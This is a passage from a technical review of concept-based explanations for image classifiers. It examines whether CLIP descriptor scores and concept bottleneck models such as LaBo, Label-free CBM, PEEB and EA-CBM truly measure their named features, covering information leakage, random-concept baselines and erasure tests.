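Newer encoders are more accurate on the edited images but not always less dependent on the background. A large SigLIP 2 model labelled 63.3% of the images correctly, compared with 56.5% for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. However, 25.3% of SigLIP 2's mistakes were background-driven, compared with 17.1% of CLIP's. Background-driven mistakes therefore affected about 9% of all images for SigLIP 2 and 7% for CLIP. The most accurate model, trained on a filtered dataset called DFN-5B, labelled 65.2% correctly and made background-driven mistakes on about 6%. Agarwal and colleagues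 conclude that the choice of training data matters as much as model size.

### Whether context is legitimate evidence

A defender of descriptor scores could reply that using context is sensible. An animal with a beak almost certainly has feathers, so a photograph of a hen's head is good evidence for feathers even if few of them are in view. Menon and Vondrick formally define the score by whether a descriptor "pertains to" the image, which could include features the photograph doesn't show, such as an oriole's long tail. If the score is meant to describe the bird rather than what is visible, the nearly equal scores in the first two rows of Kazmierczak and colleagues' table are what we would want.

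A descriptor score that responds to a feature's usual context can still help the classifier predict correctly, as long as the feature is much more common with that context than without it in the photographs being classified. Beaks and feathers meet this condition almost everywhere. Boats and water meet it in photographs of harbours but not of mountain lakes, and a "boat" score that responds to water would be equally high in both. A classifier that relies on such a score can be accurate for years and then fail on a different collection.

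The reply doesn't justify saying that the model saw feathers, which is a claim about what in this photograph produced the score. Someone who sees smoke over a hill may rightly conclude that there is a fire without seeing it. If the score would have been just as high with the feathers hidden, the feathers did not produce it, however reasonable it was to expect them.

Inferring a feature from the look of the whole animal also makes the explanation circular. If "long tail" scored high because the bird looked like an oriole, the score can't also be independent evidence for the label "oriole", yet the chart presents the long tail as a reason for that label. The user learns only that the bird looked like an oriole, which was already clear from the label.

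As with near-duplicate descriptors, the chart can make one piece of evidence look like several. Gare and colleagues found in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* that CLIP's attribute scores are visibly correlated, so an object that scores high for "ripe" also tends to score high for "red". A beak might therefore also raise the bars for "feathers", "two legs" and "a red comb".

People most need an explanation when a photograph is unusual, which is also when inferring a feature from context is least reliable. For example, a classifier that infers feathers from beaks could correctly label a plucked hen, which still has a beak, and give "red, brown or white feathers" as the main reason.

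## When weights are trained on top of concept scores

Classification by description gives equal weight to the score for every phrase on a class's list, even if the "long tail" score mostly responds to the look of the whole bird. A concept bottleneck model learns its weights from labelled images, which might reduce the influence of misleading scores. But training rewards the model only for correct labels, and a score can help predict the label without measuring the feature it is named after.

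### LaBo and Label-free CBM

Two models made this approach practical for large datasets by replacing human concept annotations with phrases from GPT-3 and similarities from CLIP. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou et al., 2022) introduced one of them, LaBo. It collects 500 GPT-3 sentences about each class, cuts them into short phrases and removes the class name. It then keeps a fixed number of phrases per class, preferring phrases that match the training images of only a few classes and that together cover the whole pool. CLIP scores how well each phrase matches an image, and a linear layer learns how much each phrase counts towards each class, starting with higher weights for the phrases GPT-3 wrote for that class. A softmax keeps all the weights positive, so no phrase can count directly against a class.

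If v is the image embedding, tⱼ the embedding of phrase j and wⱼ its weight for a class, the class score is

Σⱼ wⱼ(v·tⱼ) = v·(Σⱼ wⱼtⱼ).

Like the plain average, LaBo is therefore a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings, with one vector per class. Its accuracy averaged 85.72% over 11 datasets when it was trained on all the training images, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier trained directly on the embeddings. With only one training image per class, LaBo did better, averaging 63.35% against 51.69%. GPT-3's phrases probably supply useful information when there are few training images.

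In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built the other model, Label-free CBM, which *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* still uses as a baseline. They ask GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, things commonly seen around it and broader categories it belongs to, so some of the concepts describe the setting by design. They then filter out phrases that are longer than 30 characters, too close to a class name, too similar to one another or rarely a good match for any training image.

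Label-free CBM takes features from a separate network, such as a ResNet, and trains a matrix to turn them into concept scores that approximate CLIP's similarities. It does not use CLIP when it classifies a new image. A penalty leaves the final linear layer with only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. On ImageNet, the model had 4,505 concepts and an accuracy of 71.95%, compared with 76.13% for the same ResNet without a bottleneck.

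The explanation is a bar chart in which each bar is a weight multiplied by a concept score. Oikarinen and colleagues first rescale each concept's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training images, so a phrase with a high raw CLIP score on nearly every photograph now gets a value near zero. In one example, "a red head" has the longest bar for a red-headed woodpecker, and another bar is labelled "NOT a rosy breast". A "NOT" bar supports the label when both the weight and the rescaled score are negative. But a negative score means only that the photograph scored below average for "a rosy breast", and the average photograph may not show one either.

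The bars and a constant for each class add up to the class score, so a weighted version of the sum claim holds. Users can also edit the model. The classifier had labelled a strainer "poke bonnet", a kind of hat, and changing the score for "a hat" from 2.70 to 0 corrected the label. Changing ten weights in the ImageNet model corrected 38 labels in the validation set and made 17 correct labels wrong. These edits show that the labels depend on the scores, but they don't show that the "hat" score measures whether an image contains a hat.

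### Information that leaks through concept scores

Leakage is information about the class that concept scores carry beyond what the concepts mean. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) give a small example with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on a set of images that contained no fours or fives. A second network then predicted from those two scores alone whether each digit was odd or even. The true value of both concepts was "no" for every image, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

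The extra accuracy was possible because the scores are graded. Suppose one digit gets 0.020 for "is a four" and another gets 0.001. Both scores mean "no", but the difference reflects the digits' shapes, and a trained network can place a cut-off between them. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the "four" scores correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied. Using that direction alone, odd digits could be told from even ones with 86% accuracy.

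In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) had found leakage a month earlier in the x-ray model of Koh and colleagues, which grades arthritis from ten clinical concepts. They trained versions with only one concept each and compared them with a predictor that received the concept's true value. The predictor given the true value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. When they trained the concept score and the final layer together, the typical error was only 0.44 to 0.50. A score for bone spurs can't predict arthritis that much better than the true value unless the score also contains other information.

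Joint training encourages leakage because it adjusts the concept scores to improve the final prediction. Margeloiu and colleagues also tested sequential training, in which the concept scores are fixed before the last layer is trained. They concluded that training this way gave no incentive for leakage and that the models performed much like the predictor with the true values. But their figures suggest some leakage, because the sequential models had a lower error than that predictor for nine of the ten concepts, by as much as 0.09, and the same error for the tenth. Mahinpei and colleagues also trained their digit model sequentially. Sequential training matters here because LaBo and Label-free CBM both fix their concept scores before training the final layer.

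Rounding every score to "yes" or "no" would remove the small differences. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, a 2022 paper on mitigating leakage, this brought accuracy back to about 50% on data where the concepts carried no information about the label. It doesn't always work so well. Mahinpei and colleagues defined meaningless concepts by cutting the space of digit images in two at random, over and over, and asking which side each image fell on. They then predicted odd or even for the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7:

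| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes/no values | Accuracy from graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.76% | 59.16% |
| 10 | 73.29% | 82.69% |
| 100 | 78.27% | 92.39% |

A network that saw all the pixels reached 99%. With enough concepts, even yes/no answers to meaningless questions contain a lot of information about the image.

### Why random concepts classify well

A trained layer can use meaningless scores because it can recover the embedding from them. For example, suppose an embedding has only two entries, x and y, and a class depends on y alone. A program computes two arbitrary scores, s₁ = 2x + y and s₂ = x − y. Since s₁ − 2s₂ = 3y, a linear layer with weights 1/3 and −2/3 recovers y exactly. If the program prints "striped coat" beside s₁ and "long tail" beside s₂, the chart will present a striped coat as a reason for the class and a long tail as a reason against it. Swapping the two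 phrases would reverse the explanation without changing any prediction.

Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general version for embeddings that lie in a subspace with m dimensions, where m may be much smaller than the number of entries, d:

1. Write the embedding as a = Uz, where z has m entries and the columns of U are m perpendicular directions of length 1.
2. Multiply a by a random matrix P with K rows, which gives K meaningless concept scores, c = Pa.
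3. Substituting for a gives c = PUz. Write M for the product PU, so that c = Mz.
4. If K is at least m, the columns of M are linearly independent with probability 1, so z = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀc.
5. The original embedding is therefore a = U(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀc.
6. If the original classifier multiplied a by a weight matrix W, the new one can multiply c by WU(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ and give the same class scores.

The last product is a single matrix, so one linear layer on top of the random scores is enough. Real embeddings don't lie exactly in such a subspace. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that they lie close to a curved surface of low dimension, and that a modest number of random scores would still preserve most of their geometry. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) proves an error bound without this assumption. With k random scores, the average squared error in reproducing a linear classifier with weight vector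 w is at most λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖², where λ is the largest variance of the embeddings in any direction. The error is zero once k reaches d.

Both proofs show only that suitable weights exist. The full reconstruction generally needs all the scores, so a layer with 30 nonzero weights per class can't carry it out. But random scores work well in practice, even with a penalty that favours few weights. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that bottlenecks with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than bottlenecks with the same number of random ones.

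The argument applies to real phrases as well as random scores. If the phrases' embeddings point in enough different directions, a trained layer can recover the image embedding from their scores. Roth and colleagues' random words worked for a different reason, since their untrained classifier kept the class name in every prompt.

Training also rules out testing the classifier by swapping descriptors between classes. When Pham and colleagues swapped name-free descriptors between bird species in an untrained classifier, accuracy fell almost to chance, because that classifier scores each class by a fixed average over the phrases assigned to it. A trained layer would learn new weights for the swapped phrases, so a trained bottleneck's accuracy provides almost no evidence that the words describe what the scores measure.

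### Random and systematic label errors

To test the scores themselves, Schmalwasser and colleagues define faithfulness without using the class label. They call a concept projection, the step that turns a network's features into concept scores, faithful if it minimises the expected error against the true concepts on the images the model has to classify. This is a weaker requirement than each score measuring the concept it is named after. If every bird in those images has both a beak and feathers, a "feathers" score that responds only to beaks could still meet the definition. But a score that doesn't meet it mismeasures the concept even on ordinary images.

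Models like Label-free CBM learn their scores from labels that another model supplies, and those labels contain mistakes. Write c* for a concept's true value, c̃ for the supplied label, ĉ for the learned score and f for any one of the network's features. For the usual linear and logistic projections, training on the supplied labels ends when the average of (ĉ − c̃)f is zero for every feature. The score is also the best one for the true concept if the average of (ĉ − c*)f is zero. Subtracting the first average from the second leaves the condition

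average of (c̃ − c*)f = 0.

So errors in the supplied labels are harmless unless they correlate with something the network detects, such as the water in the boat example.

Flipping yes/no labels at random does not quite meet the condition, because a present concept can only flip to absent and an absent one to present. If a quarter of the labels flip, the ideal score moves from 1 to 0.75 for present concepts and from 0 to 0.25 for absent ones. Present concepts still score above 0.5 and absent ones below it, so the yes/no answers remain correct.

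### A fixed rule in place of trained weights

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested CLIP's concept scores on Elements, a dataset of computer-drawn shapes to be sorted into 36 classes such as "red striped square". They trained concept scores on labels from several sources and then classified the images in two ways. One classifier learned its weights from the scores, as usual. The other applied the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, so it could succeed only if the scores measured the concepts they were named after.

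| Source of the concept labels | Concepts right | Accuracy with trained weights | Accuracy with the correct fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, a quarter flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would be right about 3% of the time. The trained classifiers are almost perfect in every row, even with Grounding DINO's labels, where the fixed, correct rule does hardly better than guessing. So their accuracy doesn't show which scores a user could believe. With CLIP's labels, the fixed rule does far better than guessing, so those scores contain some correct information about the concepts.

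Grounding DINO can have both an 85% and a 4% because, as Schmalwasser and colleagues report, it mostly failed to detect concepts that were present. Most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a detector that nearly always marks concepts as absent is usually right. But the rule depends on the colour, shape and texture that are present.

True labels can also produce bad scores if they come from different pictures. When Schmalwasser and colleagues trained the scores on abstract patterns instead of the shapes, the scores were correct for 98% of concepts in the patterns but only 77% in the shapes. The fixed rule fell to 21% accuracy, while trained weights again reached 100%. The size of this problem is easier to predict, because the concept scores transferred less well the better a simple classifier could tell the two sets of pictures apart (correlation above 0.9). This check needs no concept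 labels for the new pictures.

Schmalwasser and colleagues' check for systematic label errors is less convincing. It measures how strongly a labelling model's errors correlate with the network's features, and a lower correlation is supposed to be better. Grounding DINO had the lowest average, 0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so they prefer it by this criterion. But its labels gave by far the worst result with the fixed rule. The correlation ignores how large the errors are, and the differences between the three models are tiny.

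The drawings may be as unfair a test of Grounding DINO as of CLIP. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its failures to the change from natural images to geometric shapes, so the 4% is a poor estimate of its performance on bird photographs. The experiment is much better evidence that trained weights can completely hide such a failure.

Wrong concept scores and leakage are separate problems. The fixed rule uses each score only as its name suggests, so a standard leakage measure is zero for it by definition, even if the scores are wrong. When the scores on Elements were right for every concept, the same measure was 0.56 for the trained classifier, which used extra information in those scores.

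### Concept scores on photographs

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, Srivastava and colleagues' model, with expert annotations on three datasets. All the models used the experts' list of concepts, but the labels from vision-language models could still differ considerably from the experts' labels. Odd phrases from GPT-3 therefore can't explain the differences. In many cases, the classifiers predicted the right class from poor concept scores. For example, a model might wrongly detect a necktie in a celebrity's photograph and use it to give the correct answer, "male".

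To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class. They train one classifier on the true values of the least relevant concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts, then repeat this, adding more concepts each time. If the scores predict the class better than the true values do, they count the difference as leakage. They add that it is unclear whether leakage is always undesirable, since in some settings it has made models respond better to users' corrections. But a user who reads the chart as a list of reasons would still be misled.

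### Removing the extra information

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective, which requires each score to predict its concept but does not stop it from containing other information. In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire image and still predict its concept.

Their remedy adds a penalty for any part of a score that the concept's value can't predict. For a yes/no concept, the penalty pulls the score towards 3 whenever the concept is present and towards −3 whenever it is absent, whatever else the image shows. To measure leakage, they chose attributes outside the list of concepts and calculated how much of the uncertainty about them the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck model with the strongest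 penalty:

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, with penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (drawn scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

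On Shapes3D, the model had to name an object's shape from concepts that covered only its colour and size. The ordinary model was always right, although colour and size carry almost no information about shape. Its explanation would have listed a sphere's colour as a reason for calling it a sphere. With the penalty, accuracy fell to 30.1%, close to chance for four shapes. Almudévar and colleagues argue that such a loss is not a defect, because the concepts never contained the answer.

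The penalty worked much less well on CIFAR-10, where it barely reduced leakage. Of the five tests, this one is the closest to a descriptor classifier, because its concepts came from the GPT-3 list for Label-free CBM. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage remains difficult to remove completely on highly varied images.

Leakage also undermines corrections by users. In ordinary models, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error, which Almudévar and colleagues attribute to the extra information in the scores. A radiologist who corrected the score for bone spurs would also overwrite any other information the final layer was using from it. The penalty should help, but it ties each score to the concept labels used in training, including CLIP's mistakes if the labels come from CLIP.

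### Limiting the number of concepts

Srivastava and colleagues propose controlling leakage by allowing each class only a few concepts. They define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of nonzero weights per class and recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5. A low NEC makes the embedding harder to reconstruct and lets a user inspect every concept behind a decision. *AnyBottle* (2026), a newer design, also aims for a small set of concepts.

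A chart of only the five largest contributions can leave out much of what decided a bigger model's label. Srivastava and colleagues took models trained on the bird photographs and deleted all but the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49.21% of Label-free CBM's labels and 81.40% of LaBo's. It changed only 0.12% of the labels from VLG-CBM, which they had trained with a number of effective concepts (NEC) of 5.

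The limit makes random concepts much less accurate in most tests, but not in all of them. These are accuracies at an NEC of 5:

| Concepts | ImageNet, CLIP features | Birds, CLIP features | Birds, features from a network trained on bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.04% | 25.37% | 68.91% |
| LaBo | 24.27% | 41.97% | not tested |
| Label-free CBM | 52.88% | 31.35% | 53.51% |
| VLG-CBM | 59.74% | 60.38% | 75.79% |

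In the last column, random concepts beat Label-free CBM by 15 points and come within seven points of VLG-CBM. The network that produced the features had already learned to separate the bird species, so even a few random combinations of those features can identify a species well. Accuracy with five concepts is better evidence than accuracy with thousands, but it still depends on what the features contain before anyone names a concept.

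VLG-CBM also differs in getting its concept labels from Grounding DINO, which searches each training photograph for the listed features and draws a box around each one it finds. VLG-CBM drops features that are never found. Some of the training images are crops of these boxes, which should make the "red head" score more likely to respond to the head itself. In the examples Srivastava and colleagues give, the highest-scoring photographs do show the named feature.

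However, the detector looks only for the features that GPT-3 listed for the photograph's true class. Suppose two woodpecker species both have red heads, but GPT-3 listed "a red head" for only one of them. Every photograph of the other species is then labeled "absent" for that concept, however red the bird's head is. Because this systematic error depends on the class, the model has to learn a "red head" score that distinguishes the two species in order to match the labels. The chart would then label as "red head" a score that actually reflects the species.

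## Designs meant to make the described features carry the decision

A user who doubts that a descriptor matters can rewrite it and see whether the labels change. Menon and Vondrick present this as an advantage of their method, since the decisions depend on readable descriptors and "changing them changes the decision process". In their example, new descriptor lists for the class "wedding", with a dashiki or a kimono in place of the groom's tuxedo, raised accuracy on non-Western weddings.

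### What an edited phrase can show

Given the sum claim, an edit like this must have some effect, because a new phrase changes the class's mean vector. Random words in place of "tuxedo" would also change it, so the edit shows only that the labels depend on the text, which was already known.

The wedding test also made success very likely. Menon and Vondrick removed the overlapping class "bridegroom" from the competing labels. All the test photographs were of weddings, and extra lists can't lower the wedding class's score, so accuracy could not have fallen even if the four new lists had been nonsense. To interpret the improvement, we would need to know how much four lists with random words in place of the clothing would have helped.

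If the meaning claim is true, the kimono list should help with Japanese weddings more than with West African ones, and more than a list of random words would. That result would not be enough to establish the claim, because "kimono" probably appears online next to Japanese scenery of all kinds, and the score might respond to the scenery. A better test would compare photos of the same couple in the same place, once in kimonos and once in Western dress. If the meaning claim is true, the "kimono" score should be lower for the photo in Western dress. If the dependence claim is true, the lead of "wedding" over rival labels should also be smaller.

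All the edited prompts also contained the word "wedding", which can produce the right label even if the clothing contributes nothing. Later designs remove the class name and link each phrase to a place in the image.

### One phrase for each part of a bird

PEEB, Pham and colleagues' classifier, divides a bird into twelve parts: back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, eyes, legs, wings, nape, tail and throat. GPT-4 wrote one phrase per part for every species. It described the cardinal's beak as "stout, conical, and orange" and its crown as a "distinctive red crest".

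PEEB builds on OWL-ViT, a detector that finds objects and parts named in a text. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. The image encoder produces an embedding for each patch of the photograph.
2. For each of the twelve part names, the program selects the patch embedding most similar to the name.
3. A small network maps each selected embedding into the same space as the texts, which gives v₁ to v₁₂.
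4. The program compares each vₖ with the species' phrase for that part, tₖ, and adds the twelve results.

The score of species c is therefore

s(c, x) = v₁·t₁ᶜ + … + v₁₂·t₁₂ᶜ.

In PEEB, the class score is again a sum of phrase scores, but each phrase is compared with its own image vector. Classification by description compares every phrase with the same embedding of the whole photograph, so moving "black" from the wings to the throat would change the score only through the wording. In PEEB, the phrase would also be compared with a different patch. PEEB also uses each selected embedding to draw a box on the photograph, which shows the user where the match supposedly is.

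All species have the same twelve parts, so there is only one natural way to pair the entries in two species' lists. One species' lead over another therefore splits into twelve differences, one for each part.

PEEB is more accurate than Menon and Vondrick's classifier on CUB (64.33% vs. 53.78%), NABirds (69.03% vs. 41.01%) and iNaturalist (25.74% vs. 17.57%), but it has the advantage of training on birds. Pham and colleagues assembled about 290,000 photographs of nearly 11,000 species and trained the model to match each photograph's parts with the phrases for its species. They excluded the test photographs but kept the test species. The model never received a species name, but the species labels determined which phrases were paired with each photograph.

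PEEB's phrases really do determine its labels, since shuffling them among species cut its accuracy to 0.88%.

Pham and colleagues also added a species by editing text. PEEB had labelled a photograph of an Eastern Bluebird, a species outside its 200 classes, as an Indigo Bunting, which is also blue. They copied the bunting's twelve phrases into a new class and rewrote the ones for the throat and wings. The match between the wings phrase and the same region of the photograph rose from 0.57 to 0.74, and the label changed to Eastern Bluebird. Because the two classes share the other ten phrases, their scores differ only through the throat and wings. This edit is much more informative than the wedding one because the explanation shows exactly which terms changed the label. But it was tested on one photograph, and a full test would also count how many Indigo Buntings the model then mislabels as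 Eastern Bluebirds.

### Whether PEEB's phrases keep their meaning

Shuffling the phrases can't show whether they describe a bird or only serve as a code that identifies it. If Pham and colleagues had replaced every phrase with a random string before training, the model might still have learned to match each species' photographs with its strings. Shuffling the strings afterwards would then have reduced accuracy to chance, as shuffling the phrases did.

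Some phrases seem to have become codes for something other than their ordinary meaning. Pham and colleagues checked GPT-4's phrases for 20 species and found factual errors in 45% of them. GPT-4 described the Blue Bunting's belly as "soft, creamy white", although it is blue, and used the same phrase for one bird with a cinnamon belly and another with a yellow one. Training changed what the model matched these phrases to, so replacing them with correct ones did not improve accuracy. A user who reads "creamy white" in an explanation would therefore be misled about what the match measures. Correcting phrases did raise accuracy by an average of 10.8 points on 17 species, but Pham and colleagues chose phrases to which the model already responded correctly.

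A test on species that the model has never seen is better evidence, because random strings would be useless there. When Pham and colleagues removed all 200 CUB species from the training data, PEEB still identified 17.90% of the CUB photographs, far above the 0.5% expected from guessing, so the phrases carry some meaning that transfers to new birds. But accuracy was 64.33% when the training data included those species. A lack of photographs can't explain the lower accuracy, since the training set without the CUB species was slightly larger (244,182 photographs against 234,693).

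Training on related species with similar phrases may also explain part of the transfer. In another test, Pham and colleagues trained PEEB further on some CUB species and tested it on others. It identified 44.66% of the photographs when the training set included close relatives and 20.31% when it did not. On NABirds the difference was smaller, 28.26% compared with 24.34%.

The boxes are also weaker evidence than they look. Pham and colleagues counted a box as correct if it contained the point where a person had marked the part. The box for the nape missed that point in 68.66% of the photographs that PEEB labelled correctly and 64.79% of those it labelled incorrectly. Across all parts, the error rates were 16.14% and 16.52%, respectively. Pham and colleagues conclude that poor detection doesn't cause the wrong labels. It also follows that a correct label doesn't require the right patch, perhaps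 because each patch embedding contains information about the whole bird. In line with this, PEEB reaches 37.02% accuracy using only the part that is least often visible.

PEEB selects a patch for every part, even one that is out of view. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden tail can still get a score above zero, so PEEB still has the problem with the oriole's tail.

### Training on marked regions

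Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, train a concept bottleneck model, EA-CBM, to take its evidence for each concept from the image region that shows it. The training images are annotated with these regions, but the model doesn't need region annotations to classify new images.

With CLIP ViT-L/14, the image encoder gives a 16 × 16 grid of vectors, F(p), one for each position p. Each concept has a learned vector w and a constant b, which give the evidence at each position:

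e(p) = w·F(p) + b.

Each concept score is the average of e(p) over all 256 positions. A linear layer turns the concept scores into class scores. A user can therefore split a class score exactly, first into concepts and then into positions in the image.

Three training objectives use the marked regions:

- **Matching** makes the average feature vector inside a region more similar to the vector w of its own concept than to those of other concepts.
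- **Grounding** pushes the evidence up inside the region and down outside it.
- **Perturbation** blurs either the concept's region or another part of the same object, and trains the score to fall more when the concept's own region is blurred.

To measure localisation, Yan and colleagues find the peak of each concept's map and place a square window around it. They count a hit if the window touches the marked region or, on CUB, contains the marked point. EA-CBM beat the best of twelve other bottleneck models by 8.6 to 42.2 points on six datasets. The window covers about 16% of the image, and Yan and colleagues point out that a peak can therefore narrowly miss its target and still count as a hit.

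The table compares EA-CBM with Label-free CBM, which learns its scores from CLIP's similarities, and VLG-CBM, which learns them from a detector's boxes. "Concept" is mean average precision, which measures how well a score ranks images with the concept above images without it. "Place" is the share of localisation hits. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Label-free CBM: concept | Place | VLG-CBM: concept | Place | EA-CBM: concept | Place |
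|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS (objects) | 10.7 | 55.5 | 37.0 | 30.3 | 88.4 | 83.2 |
| Pascal-Part (objects and animals) | 41.5 | 57.6 | 81.0 | 56.5 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| MonuMAI (monuments) | 21.3 | 63.8 | 39.9 | 44.7 | 80.8 | 91.0 |
| FunnyBirds (synthetic birds) | 22.9 | 66.5 | 89.0 | 61.8 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| CUB (birds) | 18.2 | 34.3 | 19.5 | 22.4 | 32.1 | 98.4 |
| CelebA (faces) | 40.0 | 91.3 | 27.4 | 17.5 | 73.2 | 99.9 |

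The scores learned from CLIP poorly indicate whether a concept is present. LM4CV, which scores phrases with CLIP directly, does about as badly, with 10.5% on PACO-LVIS and 18.7% on CUB. This agrees with what Kazmierczak and colleagues found for parts that are in or out of view. EA-CBM uses human concept labels, so its lead comes partly from those labels.

The localisation comparison is not quite even either. Yan and colleagues count a concept that a model has dropped from its list as a miss, which lowers the scores of models that filter their concepts. They also read the maps at a different layer for models that use only CLIP's embedding of the whole image. A cleaner comparison is EA-CBM with and without its three region objectives. Without them, localisation on CUB falls from 98.4% to 17.8%, while classification accuracy hardly changes (85.9% against 86.2%).

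Marking regions is laborious, but EA-CBM still localised concepts better than every baseline when only 5% of the training images (200 photographs on CUB and 53 on MonuMAI) had concept labels and regions. However, it became worse at detecting concepts, and its concept figure on MonuMAI fell from 81.5% to 47.2%.

### Erasing the part or something else

A map that peaks on the wings does not prove that the score depends on the wings, so Yan and colleagues filled the concept's region with a uniform colour and measured how far its score fell. They then erased areas of about the same size elsewhere on the same object. If the score responds only to damage in general, erasing the named region should cause the larger drop about half the time.

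The table gives results for four versions of EA-CBM on two datasets. "Erasure" is the percentage of tests in which erasing the named region lowered the score more than erasing the control areas did.

| Region objectives in training | CUB: place | CUB: erasure | PACO-LVIS: place | PACO-LVIS: erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 66.3 | 39.9 | 57.1 |
| Perturbation only | 23.5 | 95.2 | 44.4 | 77.2 |
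| Matching and grounding | 98.2 | 66.6 | 82.9 | 61.3 |
| All three | 98.4 | 96.1 | 83.6 | 78.2 |

On CUB, matching and grounding put the map in the right place but don't make the score depend more on that region. With perturbation alone, the score depends on the region, but the map usually peaks elsewhere. A heatmap over the right part of a photograph therefore doesn't show that the score depends on that part, which has to be tested by erasing it. Only the full model passes both the heatmap test and the erasure test.

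Accurate concept prediction doesn't guarantee that a model relies on the named part either. CEM, a bottleneck model trained on human concept labels, predicted concepts on PACO-LVIS almost as well as EA-CBM (86.8% against 88.4%). But erasing the named part lowered that part's score more than the control did in only 51.3% of tests, so CEM was evidently predicting the parts from the rest of the object.

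Perturbation training exposed EA-CBM to damaged regions, so the model may have learned to treat damage to the tail as a sign that the tail is missing, which would make its erasure test results less convincing. Yan and colleagues used a different kind of fill in the test, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The results are also limited because the test measured changes in concept scores, not labels. The average drop ranged from 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations across datasets, and a drop of 0.20 may rarely change a label.

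A concept score can also depend on the right region but detect the wrong property. Many CUB concepts are colours or patterns of a part, such as wing colour. Scores for brown wings and blue wings could both depend entirely on the wings, and pass the erasure test, without distinguishing brown from blue. EA-CBM's concept figure on CUB is only 32.1%, and the region objectives did not improve it. Annotation errors may partly explain the low figure, but the training clearly did much more to make the scores depend on the right regions than to make them detect the right properties there.

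EA-CBM may also leak class information. It trains its concept scores and a class layer together, the arrangement in which Margeloiu and colleagues found the most leakage. Yan and colleagues' tests do not measure leakage.

### Reducing leakage in models that use images and text

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, address leakage directly. Their model, f-CBM, takes an image together with a text, such as a news photograph and the article's abstract, and computes concept scores from both CLIP embeddings. They define the leakage of a concept as

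max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)),

where ĉ is the model's score, c is the concept's labelled value and y is the class. I is the mutual information between two variables, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the class before one knows any concept. The measure is above zero if the score reveals more about the class than the label does. Training penalises a smooth version of this difference.

They also replace the linear layer with one that learns a curve for each concept and class, so a concept's contribution can level off at high scores instead of growing in proportion. The class score is still a sum of one contribution per concept, so a user can read the contributions from a chart.

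Moreau and colleagues tested f-CBM on news articles in four categories. Early in training, its score for "athletic performance" was high for sports, as it should be, but also differed among technology, music and food. By the end of training, the scores for those three categories were nearly the same. f-CBM's leakage was 0.005, compared with 0.388 for a version of Label-free CBM, and its accuracy was 97.7%, compared with 98.5% for a model without a bottleneck. Of the four models tested, only f-CBM improved consistently as Moreau and colleagues replaced its concept scores with the labelled values.

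But those labelled values are themselves similarity scores, from CLIP for the image and from a language model for the text. The penalty applies only to information beyond what the labels contain. If CLIP's score for "long tail" mostly reflects whether a bird looks like an oriole, the label already contains that information, and f-CBM may keep it. The method can therefore make a model faithful to CLIP's concept scores without ensuring that those scores measure the features they are named after.

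f-CBM lost more accuracy on birds. On 15 CUB species, it reached 79.3% using the smaller CLIP and 85.3% using the larger one, compared with 91.3% and 95.8% without a bottleneck. The task was also easier than ordinary image classification. Moreau and colleagues generated a text for each photograph from its recorded attributes, so the model could read some of the bird's features there without finding them in the image.

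### Asking a generative model about each descriptor

Some newer systems replace CLIP with a generative multimodal model, a language model that also accepts images. *Aperture* (2026) does this for satellite photographs, where CLIP is weak, especially on small local features. It prompts the model with a separate question about each concept, such as "In the image is a thin flare stack present?" The concept score is the probability of the answer, because a yes or no would be too coarse.

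A generative model, unlike CLIP's image encoder, processes the question and the image together, so the phrase can affect what the model computes from the image. The score is also closer to Menon and Vondrick's formal definition, because "eggs" and "salsa" can both get a probability near 1 for the same burrito.

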